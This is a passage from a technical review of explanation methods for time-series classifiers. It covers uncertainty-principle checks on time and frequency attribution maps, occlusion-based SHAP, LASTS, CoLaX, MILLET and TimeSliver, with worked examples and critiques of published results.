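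Suppose that, in a series of 1,000 time-stamps, 20 time-stamps hold all but 9% of the time map, and four entries hold all but 9% of the frequency map. The product is 20 × 4 = 80, which is below the lower bound of 1,000 × (1 − 0.6)² = 160. A sequence and its transform cannot both be this concentrated, so the two maps cannot be two descriptions of one feature.

The four entries must come from the full transform, in which each wave of a real-valued series appears twice. Rezaei and Liu's earlier frequency maps were half as long as the series. Four entries from such a map would count as eight, raising the product to 160 and removing the violation.

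The bound must hold for every choice of sets, so the algorithm tries all sizes of N_t and N_f. For each size it keeps the largest attributions, which gives the smallest possible tolerances. It skips pairs of tolerances that sum to 1 or more. A single failure counts as a violation.

*A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications* (2012) gives the same rule for continuous signals and describes its use in restoring missing parts of a recording. A signal and its transform always satisfy the rule, so nobody looks for violations there.

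### Why attributions can break the limit

Two attribution maps can break the bound because researchers compute them separately, and neither is the Fourier transform of the other. Researchers first explain the classifier over time-stamps, then place an inverse Fourier transform before it and explain the combined model over frequencies. The test uses only the sizes of the attributions, so if two maps break the bound, changing their signs could not make one the Fourier transform of the other.

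It might seem simpler to transform the time map and look for the rhythm there. This fails because, as the occlusion example showed, the time map may contain almost no trace of the rhythm. Even a perfect time map can give the wrong frequency. Suppose a linear classifier detects a wave with k cycles by using the same wave, cos(2πkn/N), as its weights. Gradient times input gives each time-stamp the weight times the value:

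cos²(2πkn/N) = ½ + ½ cos(2π(2k)n/N)

The transform of this map has peaks at zero and at 2k cycles, and nothing at k. A reader would conclude that the classifier detects a wave twice as fast as the real one.

The plain gradient is an exception. It is the slope of the score at each time-stamp, not multiplied by the value. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a Fourier coefficient is the sum of the slopes at all time-stamps, each multiplied by that coefficient's wave. This sum is a Fourier transform, apart from the sign convention. *Feature attribution in the Wavelet domain* writes out the same step for wavelets. Plain gradients in time and frequency are therefore a Fourier pair, so they satisfy the bound for any classifier.

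### Tests with planted shapes and rhythms

Rezaei and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on raw values: a fully connected network, ResNet, InceptionTime, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They explained each with seven methods: integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, LIME, the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline, and GradientSHAP averages gradients over several baselines. DeepLIFT did not work with the TCN.

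Their synthetic data set has two classes, each with its own shape of 20 time-stamps and its own rhythm. Half of the training series contain only the shape and half only the rhythm, so an accurate network has to learn both. The researchers also added other shapes and another rhythm that carry no information about the class. The test series contain the shape, the rhythm or both. Ideally, only the series with both would break the bound.

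The table shows how often DeepLIFT's maps did so for the two networks with the clearest results.

| Test series | ResNet, class 0 | ResNet, class 1 | InceptionTime, class 0 | InceptionTime, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and rhythm | 76% | 0% | 78% | 8% |
| Shape only | 0% | 0% | 42% | 44% |
| Rhythm only | 2% | 0% | 6% | 2% |

ResNet's class 0 breaks the bound, as the argument predicts, but its class 1 never does, although the class 1 series also contain both features. One reason is that networks do not rely on the two features equally. In the fully connected network, the average activation for class 0 was 2.95 with the rhythm alone and 0.80 with the shape alone. When a series contained both, the rhythm dominated even the map over time, and there were no violations with DeepLIFT. For ResNet's class 0, the activations were closer, at 0.77 and 0.59. Other networks had not learned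 the shapes well. The transformer, for example, correctly labelled only 38% of the class 0 series that contained a shape alone.

DeepLIFT may be right to highlight a distracting rhythm in series whose only planted feature is a shape, although InceptionTime's violations there look like errors. To find the cause of these violations, Rezaei and colleagues gave trained networks single sine waves of many frequencies and strengths. In convolutional networks, a strong slow wave and a weak fast one could produce the same response, so a distracting rhythm could activate a class.

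The other methods separate the groups less well. ResNet's occlusion maps broke the bound for 8% and 10% of the series with both features in the two classes, but for 20% and 22% of those with only a rhythm, so a user could not infer from a violation that the series contained two planted features.

### Forecasting and classification

The real data consisted of five classification sets and six forecasting sets, in which the network predicts a future value instead of a class. Most of the forecasting sets have daily or seasonal cycles. The table shows how often integrated gradients violated the bound for four of the networks.

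| Data | Fully connected | ResNet | InceptionTime | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classification* | | | | |
| MIMIC, adults or newborns (3 sets) | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| FordA (engine noise) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| StarLightCurves | 10% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| *Forecasting* | | | | |
| Los Angeles temperature | 1% | 45% | 21% | 32% |
| Dhaka share price | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Valencia air quality | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
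| San Francisco traffic | 79% | 58% | 55% | 0% |
| Pedestrian counts | 11% | 24% | 16% | 9% |
| Australian electricity demand | 58% | 95% | 84% | 39% |

Violations were common in several forecasting datasets but mostly rare in classification, which weakens the case for always giving users of a classifier both a time map and a frequency map. Exceptions included gradient times input on one MIMIC dataset, where the violation rate was 17% for ResNet and 23% for InceptionTime.

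The rate at which explanations broke the bound also depended heavily on the attribution method. For ResNet on the Dhaka share price, integrated gradients broke the bound in every series and occlusion in none. Whether a network uses one feature or two doesn't depend on the method used to explain it, so at least part of each rate must come from the method.

LIME violated the bound in 64% to 100% of series across all networks and data sets, because the version tested keeps only a few features in any domain. To fix this, Rezaei and colleagues ran LIME 100 times with different random seeds and combined the results. For a rhythm, each run picks different parts of the wave, and together they cover all of it. The violation disappeared in their example. They describe this example in the text as a series with the rhythm, but in the caption as one with both a shape and a rhythm. If the caption is right,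 the combined maps satisfy the bound on the kind of series the test should detect.

The plain gradient did not break the bound in any experiment. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this is because it has no baseline, which is close to the real reason, that the chain rule guarantees the result. Finding no violations therefore checks that the software works but provides no evidence about the networks.

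### Star light curves and the newborns' mean

StarLightCurves is one of the few datasets where we can compare the maps with known physics. Each series records a star's brightness over one cycle, averaged over many cycles. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, which rise as a star gets dimmer, so a dip in light appears as a peak.

A Cepheid is a star that expands and contracts, and its light curve resembles a single sine wave. For one Cepheid, the attribution over time covers almost the whole series, and the attribution over frequencies falls on the slowest wave. The two attributions agree and satisfy the bound.

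An eclipsing binary is a pair of stars that pass in front of each other, which dims their combined light twice in each orbit. Integrated gradients on the TCN highlights the two resulting peaks in the time map, as an astronomer would hope. In the frequency map, one frequency has a strongly negative attribution. When Rezaei and colleagues removed the wave at that frequency from the series, crests like those of a Cepheid appeared between the eclipses. They conclude that the time map shows the eclipses, while the frequency map shows the wave that keeps the rest of the curve flat.

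This reading is plausible, but the attribution's negative sign seems inconsistent with it. A negative attribution normally means that the wave lowered the score of the class being explained, so removing the wave should raise that score rather than make the curve look like the other class. Running the TCN on the altered curve would have settled this, but Rezaei and colleagues show only the curve's shape.

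The MIMIC recordings give a more practical reason to look at both maps. They are not z-normalised, and the average level of the training series differs considerably between adults and newborns. In one example that breaks the bound, the time map marks an unusual local shape while the frequency map marks the mean. A user who saw only the time map might think that the network had learned a medical sign and miss the difference in level. This is better evidence than Vielhaben and colleagues had for their heartbeat classifier, because the means are known to differ between the classes, but it does not prove that the network used them.

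### What a violation proves

A violation proves that the two maps are not transforms of each other. It does not prove that the model uses both highlighted features, which is what Rezaei and colleagues say about their forecasting examples. A very simple forecasting model is a counterexample.

Suppose a model's forecast is simply the last value of the series. The input is a pure wave of 1,000 time-stamps that ends on a crest of value 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients over time gives the last time-stamp an attribution of 1 and every other time-stamp 0. Over frequencies, it gives ½ to each of the wave's two entries and 0 to the rest, because the input contains no other wave. Multiplying the number of nonzero attributions in time by the number in frequency gives 1 × 2 = 2, far below the bound of 1,000, even though the model does not detect rhythm.

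This happens because integrated gradients, like DFT-LRP, multiplies by each frequency's strength in the series. A series with a few strong frequencies therefore tends to produce a concentrated frequency map, whatever the model has learned. The plain gradient does not multiply by strength. For the same model, it gives the last time-stamp a slope of 1 and all 1,000 frequencies slopes of equal size, so the product is exactly 1,000.

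This could explain much of the difference between forecasting and classification. For the temperature and pedestrian data, the time maps marked the last time-stamp and the frequency maps marked one frequency. Rezaei and colleagues infer that the networks combined recent values with a cycle, but a network that mostly copied the last value of a cyclical series would produce similar maps. The share price is the most suspicious case because it has no obvious cycle to learn, yet integrated gradients broke the bound in every series for two networks.

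One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to keep the last few values and replace the earlier ones with a series that has a different rhythm. If the forecast stayed the same, the network would not be using the rhythm. This would be a better test than removing the highlighted frequency, which also changes the last value and so would not distinguish the explanations.

Maps can also violate the bound because they are wrong. With DeepLIFT, InceptionTime's maps violated it in 100% of the FordA series, while the five methods other than LIME violated it in none. Rezaei and Liu had tested the same combination in 2024, with a network of the same accuracy (93.41%). In all five domains they tried, zeroing the features that DeepLIFT highlighted changed none of the labels. Showing a user both of these maps would have given them two misleading explanations instead of one.

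The absence of a violation is just as hard to interpret, as Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge. Two maps that each spread over 100 entries have a product of 10,000 and pass easily, even if they are unrelated. The bound is also very loose. Candès and Romberg proved in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions* that for almost all choices of time-stamps and frequencies, no signal can be confined to both sets, even when the sets together contain nearly a fixed fraction of N. The product rule only excludes sets of about √N entries each. Many pairs of maps that pass the test therefore probably do not match. Rezaei and colleagues plan to loosen the test to catch more of them, though this will also cause some false alarms.

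### Other ways to combine the domains

Two separate maps are also hard to combine, because integrated gradients distributes the whole score in each domain. A score of 5 appears as a total of 5 over time and another 5 over frequencies. If the shape contributed 3 and the rhythm 2, adding the maps would count both twice. The user has to recognise that the faint background in each map is the contribution that appears as a peak in the other.

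A single description that contains both spikes and waves would avoid this. Candès and Romberg showed that a signal made of a few spikes and a few sine waves usually has only one sparsest description of this kind. Their result concerns signals, not attributions, but it suggests that there can be a definite way to divide the evidence between the two domains. Rezaei and colleagues call for an attribution method designed to locate both kinds of feature.

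Kechris and colleagues come closest to this with a forecasting example. They split a series into an exponential trend and a repeating season, then explained the forecasts of TimesFM, a large pretrained model. The map over time mostly highlighted the last few values. The map over components attributed 7.5 units of a one-step forecast to the trend and −1.96 to the season. For a more distant forecast, the error grew from 0.2 to 2.14, mainly because the model underestimated the trend by 21%, while the error for the season was 5.1%. The two components' contributions add up to the forecast, so none of it is counted twice. However, the method would also attribute part of the forecast to each component if a model simply copied the last value, so these numbers do not show that TimesFM represents trends and seasons separately.

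Their tests on other data show why no fixed choice of domain works. They removed important features and measured how much the prediction changed. On Wafer, a data set from chip manufacturing, Fourier attributions scored 0.77 and TIMING, a time-domain method, scored 0.67. On PAM, a data set of physical activity recordings, TIMING led by 0.46 to 0.21 when averages replaced the removed values, but the two scored about the same when zeros replaced them.

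MIX, a method by Tran and colleagues, uses the most important segments in the best wavelet view of a series to guide the attributions in the other views. It builds the views by repeatedly replacing neighbouring values with their averages and differences. Across 33 combinations of data set and network, MIX was the most faithful method in 24 and the most robust in 27. On synthetic data, noise hid the true features in the raw series, but MIX found them among the differences. The researchers conclude that no single view is always best.

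These results support looking beyond the time domain more directly than the uncertainty principle does, because they measure the effect on the classifier. They do not show that users need two maps, since MIX can convert its selected features to one preferred view. The two approaches can also conflict. MIX uses evidence from one view to adjust another, which makes sense if both reflect the same feature. But if one view shows a shape and another shows an unrelated rhythm, the adjustment could blur the distinction that Rezaei and colleagues want to preserve.

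A joint time-frequency map is a simpler option. Chung and colleagues give the example of two classes whose important regions overlap in time. Colouring the shared region shows a user where to look but not how the classes differ. A joint map can also separate the classes by frequency there.

Some newer work still favours one domain. *FreqLens* (2026) attributes forecasts to frequencies and argues that scores for individual time-stamps cannot directly identify periodic patterns. That is a good reason to add a frequency map, but explaining a forecast that also depends on the latest value still requires a time map, because a single value has no frequency.

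## Fourth view: explain the raw input directly, or build position into the classifier

A researcher can avoid mapping features back to time-stamps. One way is to hide parts of the raw series and record how the classifier's output changes. This works with any features the classifier computes. Another way is to design a classifier whose score is a sum with one term for each stretch of the series, so computing the prediction also produces the saliency map.

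### Hiding parts of the raw series

Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, treat everything between the raw series and the class probability as one function, f. To explain f's output for a series x, they use SHAP in five steps:

1. Cut x into segments of nearly equal length. A GunPoint series gets 30 segments of five time-stamps each.
2. Choose a replacement series r of the same length as x.
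3. Pick some segments at random and overwrite them with the values of r at the same positions.
4. Run the classifier on the altered series and record the probability of the class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times, then fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the segments left visible.

The linear model is

g(z) = f(r) + Σₖ φₖ zₖ

where zₖ is 1 if segment k is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient φₖ is the segment's SHAP value and sets its colour on the map. The values add up to f(x) − f(r). LIME follows the same steps but weights the altered copies differently.

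For example, the ROCKET filter −1, 0, 1 gives four positive responses out of six on the series 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 4, 4. Let the feature f be the proportion of positive responses. If we cut the series into two halves, there are only four combinations of visible and hidden halves, so we can try them all.

| Visible part | Hidden values set to 3, the series mean | Hidden values set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
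| Both halves | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| First half only | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| Second half only | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Neither half | 0 | 0 |

With the mean as replacement, showing the first half raises f by 4/6 if the second half is hidden and by 2/6 if it is visible. The average is 3/6, and the same calculation gives the second half 1/6. This attributes a number computed over the whole series to specific parts of it. But with zeros as replacement, each half gets 2/6. A 3 after the 2s continues the rise, so the filter still responds positively across the join, while a 0 turns the rise into a drop.

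The same procedure works for SFA words, which Le Nguyen and colleagues left off their maps. Mujkanovic and colleagues explained WEASEL's decision on a GunPoint series from the Gun class, and the map mainly highlighted the draw. For a classifier based on shapelets, which are short characteristic stretches of the training series, the map highlighted the end, where the series lacked the dip seen in the Point class.

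They say both maps confirm earlier work. But for WEASEL they cite Le Nguyen and colleagues, whose GunPoint maps came from SAX words in a different classifier, so the agreement is weak evidence about WEASEL.

### Segments, replacement values and cost

If there are too few segments, two separate peaks may fall into one segment and share a colour on the map, but if there are too many, there are not enough samples to estimate their values reliably. Thirty segments can be visible or hidden in about a billion combinations, and the linear model is fitted to 1,000 of them.

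*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments, using four classifiers and five data sets. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanation more than the cutting method did, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as those chosen by algorithms that search for natural break points. There were exceptions, including MiniRocket on GunPoint, where results varied noticeably with the segments or the replacement values.

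They also divide each segment's SHAP value by the segment's length before colouring its time-stamps. The values of the time-stamps then add up to the segment's value, so a long segment does not get more total colour just because of its length. When all segments are the same length, this only changes the scale of the map.

The replacement values are harder to choose. Mujkanovic and colleagues offer zeros, the average at each time-stamp, the average over all time-stamps, random noise around either average, and a real series from the data set. All except the real series are meant to remove information without adding any, but they can produce series unlike any in the classifier's training data. For example, filling one segment of the GunPoint plateau with the overall average makes the hand appear to drop and return within five time-stamps.

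A real series avoids this within each segment, though the values can still jump at the joins. A replacement that resembles x also makes the hidden segments look unimportant, because hiding them changes almost nothing. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over ten replacement series from each class. For GunPoint, one map takes about 10 × 2 × 1,000 = 20,000 runs of the classifier, whereas MrSEQL's mapping only converts the series to words and looks up the weights.

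### What a probe cannot tell

timeXplain can also hide frequency bands. It divides the spectrum into bands that get wider towards high frequencies, then removes a band with a filter or replaces it with the same band from another series. A user has to decide whether to hide segments or bands, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that the wrong choice produces artefacts. Suppose a classifier uses only frequencies. Hiding a spike weakens some of those frequencies and changes the output, so the map marks the spike. The map correctly records how the classifier behaved, but the classifier has no feature for spikes.

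Their comparison of eight classifiers on 33 data sets contains a likely case. For each pair of classifiers, they measured how closely their segment values agreed on the same series. Most median correlations were below 0.40, but the one between TSF and RISE was 0.56. TSF works on intervals of the raw values, while RISE works only on frequencies. A user who saw both maps could not tell which classifier used frequencies.

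The main limit of explaining the raw input directly is that the resulting map describes how the classifier behaves when stretches of the series change, not the features behind that behaviour. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which part of an exercise to correct. But a developer who suspects that WEASEL relies on background hum needs to know about the feature, and a map over segments will not identify it. Mujkanovic and colleagues call for a technique that detects and removes such artefacts. With it, users would not need to know the classifier's domain in advance.

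### LASTS: realistic alternatives and rules

Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (2023), object that the choice of segments and replacement values is arbitrary. Their method, LASTS, generates whole alternative series instead of overwriting parts of one. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress a series into a few numbers and then rebuild the series from those numbers.

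Spinnato, Guidotti and Monreale describe the steps in a short *ERCIM News* article. LASTS compresses the series, then searches near the compressed version for the closest point that gets a different label from the classifier when rebuilt as a series. It generates many more points around that boundary, rebuilds them as series and uses the classifier to label them. The saliency map comes from the difference between the original series and the closest one with a different label.

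LASTS then describes the generated series by the short subsequences they contain, using shapelets or SAX words, and trains a small decision tree to predict the classifier's labels. The tree gives a factual rule, which lists the subsequences whose presence or absence leads to the series' label, and a counterfactual rule, which gives conditions that lead to another label. The rules can therefore show that a subsequence is absent, which a map over time-stamps cannot do and for which BORF needed a second plot.

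In their example, a classifier labels a heartbeat from the ECG5000 data set as normal. The map highlights the last part of the series, where normal beats have a pronounced V-shape. The factual rule requires a subsequence found in normal beats, and the counterfactual rule requires its absence. The map and the rules do not cover exactly the same stretches, and Spinnato and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

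LASTS needs only labels, so it suits ROCKET, which is usually followed by a Ridge classifier that does not output probabilities. Its weakness is the autoencoder, which rebuilds realistic series only if it has learned the data well. The autoencoder may also change several stretches of a series when changing one would have altered the label, and the map would then colour all of them. The rules have a similar limit, since they describe a tree that imitates the classifier near one series.

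### CoLaX: the same shape in different contexts

A shape can be evidence for a class in one series and irrelevant in another. For instance, a spike in a heartbeat recording may mean one thing during exercise and another at rest. *CoLaX* accounts for this when choosing which segments to hide. It builds on *ShapeX* (2025), which selects segments that match learned shapes and gives each a Shapley value.

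CoLaX trains a helper network with two parts. One part learns a few short shapes and measures how well each shape k matches the series at each time-stamp t, giving an activation A between 0 and 1. The other part summarises the whole series and adjusts the activations:

adjusted A = wₖ · A · (1 + α cₜ)

The weight wₖ depends on the whole series, so the same shape can count more in one series than in another. The value cₜ measures how clearly the surroundings of time-stamp t match a learned type of context, and α sets how much this matters. Stretches where the adjusted activation exceeds a threshold become segments.

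CoLaX then hides these segments in different combinations, fills each gap with a straight line between its ends, and runs the original classifier. The Shapley values therefore come from the classifier's outputs, and the helper network only selects which segments to test. Each time-stamp receives the largest absolute Shapley value among the segments that cover it, so the map does not show whether a segment supported the class or counted against it.

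The main tests used four synthetic data sets in which the number or type of planted shapes determines the class. The score, AUPRC, is 1 if every time-stamp of the planted shapes ranks above all the others. CoLaX averaged 0.888, compared with about 0.685 for ShapeX, the strongest of eight other methods. CoLaX's average fell to 0.637 when one fixed set of shape weights for all series replaced the context.

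Context helped most when the shapes did not stand out. In one data set with shapes of equal amplitude, removing the context lowered the score from 0.933 to 0.290. In the matching data set with taller shapes, the score fell only from 0.977 to 0.902.

CoLaX's advantage is much smaller on heartbeats. It scored 0.741 to ShapeX's 0.723, but ShapeX was ahead on separate measures of precision (0.840 to 0.765) and recall (0.696 to 0.674). CoLaX took 35 seconds to explain a set of ECG5000 heartbeats, about as long as ShapeX took.

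CoLaX can miss evidence because the helper network learns from the true labels, not from the classifier's decisions. If the classifier relies on an accidental pattern that the helper has not learned, no segment covers that pattern, and its time-stamps get a value of zero without being tested. Finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to explain a classifier. CoLaX's developers describe its explanations as correlational, not causal. They tested it only on Transformer networks, but it needs just a classifier's outputs, so it could in principle explain WEASEL or ROCKET.

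ECG5000 also shows how hard it is to judge these methods by eye, because each map looks sensible beside the description of the data that accompanies it. The CoLaX paper criticises ShapeX's helper network for responding to the tail of the heartbeat, which it calls an artefact, and praises its own for responding to the QRS complex and the T wave. The LASTS example, however, treats the end of the same kind of series as the main difference between normal and abnormal beats.

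### MILLET: a score for every time-stamp

The alternative to probing is a classifier that keeps track of position. Many neural networks for time series compute a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each time-stamp. They then average the embeddings and classify the average, which discards the positions. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, reverse the order. Their framework, MILLET, classifies each time-stamp's embedding separately and then averages the results. In its best version, the class score is

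score = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ yⱼ

where m is the length of the series, yⱼ is the class score from time-stamp j's embedding, and aⱼ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The share of time-stamp j is aⱼyⱼ/m, and the shares add up to the score exactly.

This does not reduce accuracy. On 85 UCR data sets, average accuracy across three kinds of network rose from 84.1% to 84.6%. The best network reached 85.6%, compared with 85.7% for MultiRocket combined with Hydra. The map needs only one run of the network, which made it over 800 times faster than SHAP on a synthetic data set of web traffic. SHAP treated each of the 1,008 time-stamps there as a separate feature, and for one network its ranking was worse than random.

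### Learned symbols

SAX assigns letters by fixed rules, but a network can also learn its own alphabet. *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* trains an autoencoder that encodes each series as a sequence of symbols from an alphabet of 32. Each block of the network halves the sequence length, so one block turns a GunPoint series into 75 symbols and five blocks turn it into 5. A linear classifier then uses the presence or absence of single symbols and pairs of symbols.

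Each symbol depends on a limited stretch of the series, which can be worked out from the filter sizes. With three blocks, a symbol covers 15 time-stamps and a pair covers 23. The network can also turn a symbol back into a curve, so a reader can see what the symbol stands for without choosing an example. A SAX word shows this less clearly, because many different curves share the same word.

On GunPoint, the classifier used 21 of 1,126 possible features. The pair "Fx" had the largest weight, and it decodes to the way the hand rises in the Point class. Accuracy was 94.0%, below SAX-VSM's 98.7%, but over 25 UCR data sets the learned symbols averaged 79.3%, compared with 77.0% for a similar classifier on SAX words. Finding the position still requires tracing a symbol back to its stretch of the series, so this method is more a forerunner of a built-in score than an example of one.

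### TimeSliver: symbols and position in one sum

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, combine simple symbols with a network whose score splits into shares for short windows. For a single channel, the classifier works as follows:

1. Assign each value to one of n ranges, so that every time-stamp gets its own letter. SAX would average several values first.
2. Slide a window of m values along the series. For each window k, record the fraction of its time-stamps that have letter i. Call this fraction Zₖᵢ.
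3. Apply a set of learned filters to the same window. Call the result of filter j Qₖⱼ.
4. For every pair of a letter and a filter, multiply the two numbers in each window and add up the products: Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ.
5. Multiply each Pᵢⱼ by a learned weight wᵢⱼ and add up the results to get the class score.

The product for letter i is zero in every window without that letter and largest in windows full of it, so each Pᵢⱼ summarises the output of filter j wherever the series was in range i. The size of P does not depend on the length of the series, which keeps the network small, with about 5,000 to 20,000 trainable parameters.

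The order of the sums in steps 4 and 5 doesn't matter, so we can add up the windows last:

score = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ Σₖ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ)

The bracket on the right is window k's exact share of the score.

In this example, the series is 0, 1, 5, 4 and each window holds two values. Values below 3 get the letter a, with a weight of 0.5, and the others get b, with a weight of 1. The only filter subtracts the first value in each window from the second.

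| Window | Fraction a | Fraction b | Filter result | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 5 | ½ | ½ | 4 | 3 |
| 5, 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The shares add up to 2.5. Calculating the score through P gives the same result, since the products add up to 3 for a and 1 for b, and 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5.

### From exact shares to the published map

TimeSliver rescales these exact shares before displaying them. For each pair of a letter and a filter, it separates the positive contributions from the negative ones and divides each group by its largest member. It then multiplies the results by the size of the pair's weight and adds them up across pairs. In the example, the three windows get positive scores of 0.25, 1.5 and 0, and negative scores of 0, 0 and 1. The fall from 5 to 4 had a third as much influence as the rise from 1 to 5, but its score on the map is two thirds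 as large.

Pandey and colleagues prove that, without the division, the scores add up to the class score if all contributions have the same sign. The contributions don't need to have the same sign, because without the division a window's positive score minus its negative score always equals its exact share.

The division improves the map only slightly. On the four synthetic data sets below, leaving it out lowered the AUPRC from 0.94 to 0.91 on FreqSum and from 0.97 to 0.94 on SeqComb-UV, with no change on the other two. A user who wants the colours to add up to the score can therefore omit it with little loss. Keeping positive and negative contributions separate matters more. When Pandey and colleagues merged them, the AUPRC fell to 0.75 and 0.70 on the two SeqComb sets, probably because they cancelled each other within a window.

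### TimeSliver's experiments

The location of the evidence is known in the synthetic data sets. In FreqSum, two of the six channels each contain a wave lasting 100 of the 500 time-stamps, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. In the SeqComb sets, the class depends on a pair of rising or falling stretches in one channel (UV) or several (MV). In LowVar, the class depends on a stretch with unusually little variation.

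| Data set | TimeSliver | Best of the other methods | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| LowVar | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

TimeSliver explained its own predictions, while integrated gradients and most of the other methods explained a convolutional network. The two networks were about equally accurate on these data sets, but they may have relied on different parts of the input, so the gap may not be due to the explanation methods alone.

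TimeSliver's lead almost disappears on recorded data. Pandey and colleagues ranked the time-stamps and trained new networks on only the highest-ranked ones. They repeated this with more and more time-stamps and averaged the accuracy. TimeSliver scored 84.0 on brain recordings made during sleep, compared with 83.2 for integrated gradients, and 93.9 on FordA, compared with 93.7. On animal sounds, it scored 74.3 and the next best method 73.2.

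The symbols improve the maps but not the accuracy. Replacing the letter fractions with a projection of the raw values left accuracy about the same but lowered the AUPRC by 17% on average over the synthetic sets. Pandey and colleagues explain that, without symbols, large values attract attribution just because they are large. The kind of symbol seems to matter little, since the AUPRC on FreqSum was 0.93 with SFA and 0.94 with the simple ranges. A classifier can therefore use Fourier letters and still give each window a share of the score, although this result comes from a single synthetic data set.

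As a classifier, TimeSliver averaged 75.6% on 26 multivariate data sets from the UEA archive, the counterpart of the UCR archive for series with several channels, compared with 74.3% for InceptionTime and 70.2% for ROCKET. TimeSliver did worse than the convolutional network on two of the data sets used to test the explanations, with 72% against 78% on sleep recordings and 88% against 92% on FordA.

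### Exact about the last step

A built-in score exactly describes the calculation that produces it, but that calculation may start from numbers that already mix several time-stamps. Suppose a network's first layer copies each value ten positions to the right, and the rest of the network detects spikes. A spike at time-stamp 20 then appears in the embedding of time-stamp 30. MILLET's formula would assign the evidence to time-stamp 30, so the map would be wrong even though the shares add up exactly to the score.

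No network would learn exactly this, but Early and colleagues found a milder version. The convolutional layers in their networks padded the ends of each series with zeros, which created a false signal that biased the models towards the start and end. Padding with the first and last values instead of zeros reduced the problem. On the synthetic web traffic, the best model highlighted both single spikes and the regions around them, as one would expect if neighbouring embeddings share information.

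TimeSliver limits the mixing because it has only one layer of filters before the sum. A window's share depends on the m values in that window and, for some data sets, on its position in the series. In the sleep recordings, m is 10 and each series has 3,000 values, so evidence stays within nine time-stamps of its source.

The same restriction limits what the classifier can compute. If the score is a sum of separate window terms, the classifier cannot multiply a value near the start by a value near the end. Yet Pandey and colleagues report 76% accuracy on a synthetic problem defined by such products, close to that of the best other network, and credit this result to the fully connected layer after P. A purely linear layer could not represent the products. Either the classes could be told apart in an easier way, or the layer was not purely linear in that experiment, in which case the shares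 would not have been exact.

Maps built from short windows also do not show what pattern the classifier found. On FreqSum, TimeSliver locates the 100 time-stamps that contain a wave, but its map does not show the frequency, which decides the class. To find the frequency, a reader would have to inspect the filters and their weights, as with any other transformed feature. Longer windows could hold more of a slow wave, but on FreqSum the maps became less accurate once windows exceeded ten values, because the model marked whole windows as relevant when only a small part of each was.

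## How precisely a feature can be placed in time

The four views disagree partly because they concern different features. A piece of a SAX word summarises the values at a few neighbouring time-stamps, while a Fourier coefficient of the whole series depends on every time-stamp. The table lists the main features for a GunPoint series of 150 time-stamps, roughly from most to least local.

| Feature | Where its evidence lies | Time-stamps involved |
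|---|---|---|
| Piece of a SAX word ("cbaab", window of 42) | Under the matching letters | about 13 |
| SFA letter or word (window of 42) | Throughout the window | 42 |
| Maximum of a ROCKET filter of length 9 | One placement of the filter | within a span of 9 to 145 |
| Proportion of positive responses | Every placement of the filter | 150 |
| Fourier coefficient of the whole series | Throughout the series | 150 |

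### Words

MrSEQL cuts each window of 42 time-stamps into 16 segments, so each letter covers about 2.6 time-stamps and the five letters of "cbaab" cover about 13. By the same calculation, the ten GunPoint features with the largest coefficients cover from about 5 time-stamps ("da" in windows of 42) to about 33 (a ten-letter feature in windows of 53).

These numbers slightly understate the uncertainty in position because Le Nguyen and colleagues drop repeated words, so one recorded word can stand for several neighbouring windows. If five windows in a row give "cbaab", the word lies somewhere within 13 + 4 = 17 time-stamps.

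A SAX letter also depends on values outside its own segment, because MrSEQL standardises the whole window before averaging. In the earlier example, the series 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 4, 4 gave the word "abdc". Raising the last two values from 4 to 8 gives "aacd". The second letter changes from b to a although its two 2s are unchanged, because the window's mean has risen from 3 to 4 and its standard deviation from 1.58 to 2.74. Colouring the 13 time-stamps under "cbaab" shows where the shape is, but the other 29 in the window also affect whether its values count as high or low.

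An SFA letter cannot be narrowed in this way. The Fourier formula multiplies each value in a window of length w by a factor of size 1/w, whatever its position, so changing any one standardised value by 1 moves the coefficient by the same distance. A single letter records only the real or the imaginary part of the coefficient. The real part gives no weight to values where the cosine crosses zero, but the imaginary part gives those values the most weight. Unlike a shorter piece of a SAX word, which covers fewer time-stamps, a shorter piece of an SFA word describes fewer waves over the same time-stamps.

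### Maxima and proportions

A ROCKET filter of length 9 with dilation d reads nine values spaced d time-stamps apart, so it spans 8d + 1 time-stamps. Dempster and colleagues draw the dilation at random on an exponential scale, up to the largest that fits the series. By this rule, the largest dilation for GunPoint is 18, and about a quarter of its length-9 filters have a dilation of 1 and span 9 time-stamps. The median filter spans 33 time-stamps, and about a fifth of the filters span more than half the series.

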